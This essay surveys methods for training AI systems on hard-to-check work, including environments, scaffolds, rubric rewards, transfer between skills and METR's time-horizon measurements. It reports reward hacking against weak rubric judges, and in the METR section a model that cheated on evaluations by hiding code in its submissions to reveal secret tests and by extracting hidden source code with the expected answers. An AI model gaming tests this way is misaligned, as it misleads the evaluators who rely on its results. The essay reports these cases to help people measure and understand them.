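One way to deal with ungradable work is to split it into parts that a program can grade. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* argues that more work is verifiable than it seems, if you count all the necessary components of a task. Besiroglu and colleagues use the example of an infrastructure engineer. "Build a reliable system" is too vague to score, but an environment could switch off a server, send ten times the usual traffic or attempt a known attack, and measure whether the system keeps working. These tests apply to the finished design, so they reward good design choices even though no expert has explained them. But they miss weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate, and they don't measure whether it was the right system to build.

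A second approach is to score a model's predictions against outcomes that the trainer already knows. The start-up E.env does something close to this by generating financial research tasks from real market data, where an agent must commit to a decision before seeing its consequences. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest having a model predict an experiment's result, which an AI company could score against its records of past experiments. But those records cover only the experiments that researchers chose to run, so they cannot show what the company missed by rejecting an idea. A model trained on them might become good at forecasting ordinary experiments and still overlook an unusual one worth trying.

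Builders can also work backwards from finished projects. A completed pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) includes a description, the new code and often some tests. Brown explains that a builder can remove the new code, keep the tests, and ask the model to restore the code. The task is certainly possible because a solution once existed. Builders can use the same method for document research. They write a question from a particular document, check that the document answers it, and then have the model find the document. According to ChinaTalk, data vendors spend huge sums on companies' private code repositories, partly for their records of bugs and fixes.

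Working backwards from an expert's decisions can draw on tacit knowledge, because the expert doesn't have to explain the decisions. But the verifier may check little of what made a decision good. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions might pass the same tests even though some make better design trade-offs than others.

Some of those trade-offs can be graded in hindsight, because the later history of a troubled project may show which decision caused the trouble. Brown suggests having several models analyse that history, then turning their conclusions into rubric questions that a cheaper judge can apply to new attempts. For a trapdoor decision, a question might be whether the design would let the company change its database later. Brown warns that models can agree on an explanation and still be wrong.

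Experts can contribute even when they cannot state their criteria. ChinaTalk describes data vendors hiring consultants and designers either to write a rubric for a good slide deck or to grade sample decks. Grading only requires them to recognise quality. But a judge that imitates their scores may pick up something superficial that good decks happen to share. Besiroglu and his co-authors therefore want specialists to work full-time on environments for months, observing where models go wrong. That would give an expert many chances to notice an unstated rule when a model breaks it.

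AI could build many of these environments. Brown describes a system called General Agent that generates tasks, attempts to solve them, and keeps those with a useful pass rate. The published version generated all its tasks before training and added none as the model improved. Its gains on other benchmarks came from imitating successful attempts. The only result reported from the separate RL experiment was that the model's score rose during training, which does not show that RL on machine-made tasks produces broader skills.

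In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build good environments mostly by itself, and that AI might reach this point in about three years. He expected AI to help human builders well before then. He also thought that better environments had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, and that further improvements would help sustain the existing trend but probably wouldn't push progress above it.

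Models could also learn from more than the scores an environment gives them. In a method called ECHO, the model learns to predict what the environment will return after each action, such as the error message from a failed command. The model can therefore learn from every response, which would ease Ord's worry about how little information RL provides. Brown reports that his company's related experiments helped in some environments but not in others.

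### What a scaffold adds

Scaffolds help after training by letting a model find its mistakes before anyone relies on the work. In the simplest arrangement, an agent writes a test for a feature, writes the feature, runs the test, reads the error and tries again. Suppose a single attempt has a 30% chance of being right and the test always detects a wrong one. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 97% chance of success. In practice they are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the task is likely to repeat the mistake on each attempt and may also build it into the test.

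Agents can catch more faults by reviewing one another's work. Two reviewers that each find 60% of the faults will together find 84% if they miss faults independently, but if both run on the same model and miss the same 40%, the second adds nothing. Adding different kinds of checks to a scaffold therefore helps more than adding copies of the same reviewer.

Companies already work this way. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) describes a team that banned hand-written code when it began in July 2025 and immediately had to find another way to make sure its code worked. Boris Cherny of Anthropic lists his company's checks in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces. Claude tests whole features as a user would and runs fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Other automated systems review the code, look for security faults and reorganise untidy parts.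 Cherny says code from Claude should meet a higher standard than human code, and can become hard to maintain without these safeguards. His comment suggests a scaffold can do some of the tidying that training fails to encourage, though he gives no measurements of how well it works.

Large groups of agents can also produce code very quickly. Willison notes that a swarm of agents made 29,684 changes in the first three weeks of Amazon's project to imitate its own cloud services. This work suits agents particularly well because they can check each response against the real service's.

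A scaffold helps much less when the agents cannot test a decision. Ten agents can debate which experiment to run, but they can't learn its result from the debate. They may still choose better by finding an earlier experiment that answers the question or by designing a cheaper one. Environments can help here too. Brown points out that developers can use the same tasks to compare scaffolds and to train the model that runs inside them.

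### Any skill, but not every skill

If training a model in one skill does little to improve its others, companies might be able to make it good at any skill they choose but not at all of them, because they would have to pay for each one separately. The market already shows signs of this. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises each dataset as a response to a specific, measured weakness, and Rane told Kantrowitz that models were diverging as some companies concentrated on coding and others on business or consumer tasks.

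Automating AI research could be feasible under these conditions, because an AI company would only need to cover its own work. Its engineers share a codebase and a limited set of tools, and it already employs experts who could design the tasks. Barber and Denain report that companies are building more environments in-house, partly because they have direct expertise in AI research. Writing training code, running experiments and diagnosing failures are skills that a company could list and train a model on one at a time.

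The Automated Coder milestone covers much less than the whole profession of software engineering. Erdil and his co-authors expect software engineering to be among the first white-collar jobs to see automation but also among the last to disappear, because engineers will move from coding to planning features and coordinating teams.

Epoch's prices give a rough idea of what it might cost to cover a field with training tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks are needed, so the counts in the first column are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

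| Assumed number of tasks | At $200 each | At $2,000 each | At $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| 100,000 | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |

In the middle case, 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each cost $200 million. If each simulated application supported 200 tasks, which is another assumption, the company would also need 500 applications, costing $10 million to $150 million in total. Together, the tasks and applications would cost at most about 5% of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

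Companies also have to pay for the compute used in training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts at each task, each using half a million tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 each time a company uses the task, or $2,400 over five uses, so 100,000 tasks would need $240 million of compute. They argue that it makes little sense to save money on creating a task that uses so much compute. Greenblatt's estimate was lower, at $10 to $1,000 of compute per task, mainly because he assumed that an attempt would cost $0.10 to $1 instead of $7.50. Both estimates date from 2025, and longer tasks would cost more.

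A leading company could therefore probably afford to cover one field, unless the field needs millions of expensive tasks. Skilled labour may be a tighter limit. At Greenblatt's rate of $100 an hour for a decent engineer, a $2,000 task takes 20 hours to build, so 100,000 of them would take about 1,000 person-years. A company could hire that many people, but it would face the quality-control problem that Barber and Denain's interviewees described. It would also have to keep replacing tasks as they became too easy for its models.

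Training a model to be good at everything would be far more expensive. Barnett and his co-authors' 10,000 years of continuous work equal about 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks. At $200 to $2,000 each, these tasks would cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion, which explains why they want to derive tasks from existing software.

These calculations don't apply to a skill that no one can score. Choosing research directions may involve only a few skills, but if the verifier for them is poor, buying more tasks will mostly teach the model to satisfy that verifier. For AI research, the number of skills is therefore a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of scoring a few of them well.

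### Dario Amodei on what remains uncertain

Amodei is more optimistic than this, because he does not think a company needs separate environments for every skill. Patel challenged him in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asking why companies would need to build environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser if models could learn as people do.

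Amodei answered by comparing RL to the history of pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and did not generalise well. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do things no one had taught it, such as continuing a numerical pattern between house sizes and prices. He thinks RL is going through the same change as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this account, the environments are meant to provide enough variety for models to develop general skill.

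He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years, between early 2027 and early 2028. He distinguished this from no longer needing software engineers, since people could move to higher-level work. He also gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center", as he calls it, would exist within ten years. He assigned about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as war. The rest reflected his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

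Patel replied that this emphasis on verification suggested doubt about whether models generalise, since people improve at tasks whether or not the results can be checked. Amodei said he was almost sure because Anthropic was already seeing substantial generalisation from verifiable to unverifiable work. If he was wrong, he expected models to master all verifiable work and carry many of those skills over to unverifiable work, but not enough to do all of it.

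He gave no measurements of this generalisation in the interview, and he runs a company that sells the models. Rane was more cautious. He told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there were fundamental limitations. Rane has the opposite commercial interest, because his firm sells environments and does better if each new skill needs its own. One founder of an environment company in Barber and Denain's study said that mathematics tasks were easy to create but that training on them did not transfer as well to other abilities.

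The two men also disagreed about learning on the job. Patel said he still hired people for simple language tasks because he could not teach a model his preferences over several months. Amodei replied that engineers rarely complained that a coding agent didn't know their company, because it could read the codebase into its context window and learn in minutes what might take a new employee months. Patel thought coding was unusual because so much of the knowledge it requires is written down. Amodei accepted there might be gaps, but thought broad training and learning within the context window could be enough. He also saw a good chance that someone would solve continual learning within a year or two.

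Most decisions in AI research are easier to check than Amodei's examples of unverifiable work. An experiment can show within days or months whether an idea worked, whereas a Mars mission might take decades. The choice of which expensive experiments to run is harder to check. If Amodei is right about coding, and his doubt about hard-to-check work is also justified, AI could reach the Automated Coder milestone before 2030 while people still chose the experiments.

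## Training experiments on tasks with no checkable answer

Amodei claimed that skill spreads from verifiable work to unverifiable work, but he gave no measurements. Published experiments provide some, though mostly on models far smaller than the ones his company sells. In most of these experiments, researchers use a model judge to score answers against a rubric instead of an answer key. They train a model on those scores, then look for independent evidence that its answers have improved.

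### From rubric to score

Much of the later work builds on *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gathered about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from its reference answer, with seven or eight criteria on average. Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid.

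One question gives a patient's blood results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. In the simplest scoring method, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

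- total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

An answer that met every criterion except the safe dose would score 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%. In the other method, which worked better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by generating 16 answers to each question and scoring each answer relative to the others. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's 1-to-10 ratings, with no rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

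The smaller gain, on multiple-choice questions, is more convincing because those questions have right answers, so a model cannot raise its score by pleasing a judge. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final test, so the larger gain may partly reflect learning to please that judge.

A further experiment, which used HealthBench's own questions for training, helps explain where the gain came from.

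| What the judge had during training, besides the question and the model's answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written with no reference answer produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and even rubrics from a model with 7 billion parameters gave 31.9%. This is encouraging for hard-to-check work, where reference answers are scarce. But a model can draw on textbooks when it writes a rubric for a medical question, and it has much less to draw on when the question is which of three experiments a laboratory should run.

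### Higher scores and worse answers

GPT-4o-mini was easy to fool as a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then had three stronger models from different companies mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Among the criteria for which Qwen had just started to earn credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in the medical training to 65% by the end, and from 63% to 75% in science. Often GPT-4o-mini had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

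A better judge removed most of this problem. When the researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that agreed with the stronger panel on about 92% of criteria, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of new credit, and that share did not grow. HealthBench scores rose until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, but still ended higher than they started.

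A judge can also reward a bad answer while applying the rubric correctly, if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the three strong models pairs of medical answers, one written before training with the better judge and one written after. The three models preferred the later answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the later answers scored higher for completeness (+1.07) but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and especially conciseness (−2.91).

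About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. People can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer might mislead. Such rubrics are poorly suited to expert engineering and research because experts show much of their judgement in what they leave out, such as an unnecessary feature or an experiment that would be inconclusive.

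*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes some of the damage to adding up points. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, and the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria, kept out of training, that physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

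As the bicarbonate example shows, this can happen because easy points make up for a missed decision. The researchers confirmed this by editing the untrained model's answers and rescoring them. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, a smaller change than a harmless rewording produced.

Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the lost quality, so length alone did not explain the loss. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. The researchers' full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

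Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but a model applied them, so the result doesn't quite show that experts preferred the untrained model. Two model judges also disagreed almost completely when they compared science answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model nearly every time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90% of pairs. In creative writing, both chose the trained model almost every time. The damage evidently varies by field, and the disagreement between these two judges leaves it unclear whether there was any in science.

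Tracking scores throughout training gives a clearer signal than comparing them once at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes marking the answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the stronger judge were only stricter, its marks would be lower throughout, but strictness would not explain why they fall while the training judge's marks rise.

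### Comparing answers in pairs

Some researchers have tried to make judges harder to fool by having them compare two answers. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba have the judge write its rubric after seeing both answers. The judge lists the differences that matter, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores one answer against the other on each criterion from −2 to +2. Software calculates the weighted average. If an answer is slightly better (+1) on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse (−2) on one with weight 1, its score is (3 − 2) / 4 = +0.25. Programs check whatever they can, such as length limits and mathematical results.

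The judge also follows a fixed set of principles about which criteria come first and which faults must always count against an answer. To improve these principles, the researchers had a model with 235 billion parameters test different versions on about 2,000 pairs of answers, and kept those that best matched people's choices. On four benchmarks, the system beat strong open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences as a single number. Using it in place of a reward model during RL also improved the model being trained. However, the four benchmarks use fixed answers, and a judge that does well on them may still fail against a model that is learning to exploit it.

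*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trains models without a stronger judge. It starts from the idea that a model may recognise the better of two short stories even if it cannot reliably write one that good. The paper compares the average quality of a single story by the model with the average quality of the story it picks as the best of several. If the picked stories are better on average, the model can recognise better work than it typically writes, and training can use that gap. Using GPT-5.2 to measure quality, the paper found a gap even when the model had only two stories to choose from, and the gap was wider for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

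In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion, which receives half of the total weight. They chose 100 steps because, when they trained models on a single criterion, the score on that criterion kept rising but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

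Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than any of the results above because people made the choice. But the comparison with training under a fixed rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, relied on GPT-5.2, which preferred the new method in 71.4% of pairs. The method also helped larger models more, with the win rate over the untrained model rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

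On HealthBench, the new method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. Judging in pairs mattered most for fiction, and adding criteria gradually mattered most for medicine. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to mark in isolation. For example, a judge can check whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects.

They hope to extend the method to research by having the judge compare each stage of a project, such as the choice of sources, before the model starts the next. This would work only if the model could already recognise the better of two research plans more often than chance. Otherwise, V would equal G and there would be nothing to train on.

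### A hundred judgements from experts

Building a rubric may not take much of an expert's time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment company Vanguard on an agent that rewords a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a judge model used to score Qwen3-1.7B's rewordings during training. The reward combined this score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

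After this training, the answer appeared in the top three search results for 74.0% of questions. Training on a simple pass or fail gave 68.0%, which was worse than searching with the user's question unchanged (71.9%). The eight attempts in a group received different pass-or-fail rewards in only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% for the combined reward. A more finely graded automatic measure fixed most of the problem of identical rewards but gave only 71.9%, so the last two percentage points came from the experts' criteria.

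The test questions had known answers, and the automatic part of the reward used them. So the experiment shows that experts' explanations can add something to an automatic check, but not what happens without one.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, cites research in which checklists consistently outperform reward models that give a single number, so the advantage in *Rubrics as Rewards* seems typical. The survey also lists the reliability of rubric generation as a topic for future research. Reported gains may be overstated, because researchers usually publish the same kind of score that the training was designed to raise, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out.

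Most of these results come from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and from answers that a judge can read in one go. They show that RL can improve open-ended work without an answer key when the judge and the rubric are good enough. None of the experiments trains a leading model to choose research projects.

### Carrying skill over from mathematics and code

A company would have less need for such judges if training on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of the model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on open-ended conversation, with a reward model scoring its replies.

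| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL on mathematics | After RL on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics improved conversation only about 70% as much as training on conversation did on Arena-Hard, and 45% as much on AlpacaEval. A model trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects did no better on open-ended requests than the one trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

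These figures fit Amodei's fallback position that many skills carry over to unverifiable work, but not enough to do all of it. They may even overstate how much carries over. The starting model had only been pretrained, so part of its improvement in conversation could come from learning to answer a request properly, which almost any RL might teach. A model also judged the conversations, and none went beyond a single reply. Training on a half-and-half mixture, with the reward model scoring everything, kept the gains in mathematics and most of those in conversation, which may be the more useful finding for a company that wants both kinds of skill.

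Transfer is unpredictable even between checkable subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on either mathematics or code improved performance in the other, mainly on problems where the model was already fairly accurate.

Transfer within coding looks stronger. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks. It also completed 5 of 20 software builds that take several hours, longer than anything in training, up from 1 before training. Its behaviour changed in the ways that the training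 tasks and reward favoured. This supports the plan of building environments for one field at a time, but provides little evidence about work outside that field.

New kinds of problem are harder still. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on programming tasks about bouncing objects. Afterwards, the model could solve harder versions of the tasks and combine skills it had learned separately. But it scored close to zero when the objects moved in a qualitatively different way, such as along a perfectly repeating path, because those problems required it to find a new pattern.

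### New ability or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or just makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by allowing many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model has probability p of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

- 1 − (1 − p)^k

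A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If RL raises the success rate to 50%, the trained model is 50 times as likely to succeed on the first try, but given several hundred tries, both models will almost certainly solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without RL training catch up with trained ones when given many tries, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Smaller experiments found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the untrained model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 tries and the trained one solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten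 problems that the untrained model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. They warn that 30 problems is a small sample and that they did not test ProRL, a method with longer training and more varied tasks, for which stronger claims about new abilities have been made.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that a model can solve a wider range of problems after learning from a stronger model's answers. A company with the most capable model has no stronger one to learn from, so it would need answers from human experts.

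The opposing case is that new abilities can arise from old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes simple skills dependable enough for a model to combine them into solutions it could not produce before. This might work because gains on each step compound. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in 1,000 tries, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 35% of tries. Yin and colleagues also found that their trained models stayed ahead of the untrained one on competition mathematics for every number of tries up to 32. The study of the 29 problems reports modest real gains in reasoning after sustained training.

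Part of the disagreement is over what counts as expanding a model's ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says RL does so only if the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly any solution. In practice, the result depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that comparing several model families and kinds of task can reconcile the conflicting results, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from about the same time, still treats the question as open.

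For hard-to-check work, RL would be very useful even if it only made good answers more common and added no new ability. A program can pick out the one correct proof among 64 attempts, but no one can easily pick out the one excellent research plan. A model that produces such a plan once in 64 tries is therefore of little use until training makes good plans common. Experts would still have to recognise good plans during training, but they would not have to sift through 64 attempts every time a company used the model.

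## Software tasks scored by machine

Most of the training experiments above used small models. For the leading models, the longest record of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks a program can score. Companies find it easiest to train models on tasks like these, so the record shows how far current methods go under favourable conditions.

### How METR measures time horizon

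METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check. The tasks in the original suite took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeeded, one in two hours and one in eight, the result is √(2 × 8), or four hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

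Each agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR searches the records for reward hacking, has people review the suspicious attempts, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

- P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t / h)^b equals one quarter. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours, and it would succeed on about a fifth of 48-hour tasks.

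The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, although people often take it to mean how long the agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

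METR's human completion times also come from people who are new to the work, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster.

### Horizons from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four, so forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on which rate continues.

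The figures below come from METR, except those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which come from Cotra's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence).

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
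| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours under METR's usual scoring | 5 to 40 hours |

METR enlarged the suite in early 2026 and corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March, so small differences between rows mean little.

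The growth rate is more reliable than any one model's horizon. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when few people attempted the task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. That error would shift every model's horizon by the same factor, so the growth rate would not change.

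If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then be underestimating both the newest models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this possibility.

Growth this fast may not extend far beyond software. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training and programs can check answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempt without external tools, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. These results fit the sceptics' first premise, that recent gains come largely from training on easy-to-check tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons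 differ greatly between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Why the suite no longer separates the best models

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough for the model to fail, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra writes that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, one or two results can move the fitted curve a long way, which is why the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also had to guess the human time most often for the long tasks.

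In May 2026, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models' 80% horizons are still within the suite's range, with Claude Mythos Preview's at about four hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness. METR (2026) detected cheating by this model more often than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

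| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

None of these three scoring methods is clearly right. Scoring the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Scoring them as successes gives credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Leaving them out removes all the data on several especially informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

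By September, METR was relying on a handful of harder tasks to test new models. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five of them, including a restricted version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR updated its chart at the same time, adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

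### Large projects with good tests

Well before that update, people had begun giving agents projects much larger than anything in METR's suite. In spring 2026, for example, Greenblatt described for Redwood Research two software projects in which agents did an estimated 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one, the agents matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, he expected them to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Changing the prompts and scaffold settings made surprisingly little difference.

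These are one person's estimates of his own experiments, and he did not reveal what the projects were. But other large projects point the same way:

- **A C compiler.** Claude wrote this almost entirely by itself. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run, so an agent can check it by compiling existing programs and seeing whether they work.
- **Bun.** Jarred Sumner ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or almost 49,000 lines a day. An agent can compare a port's behaviour with that of the original.
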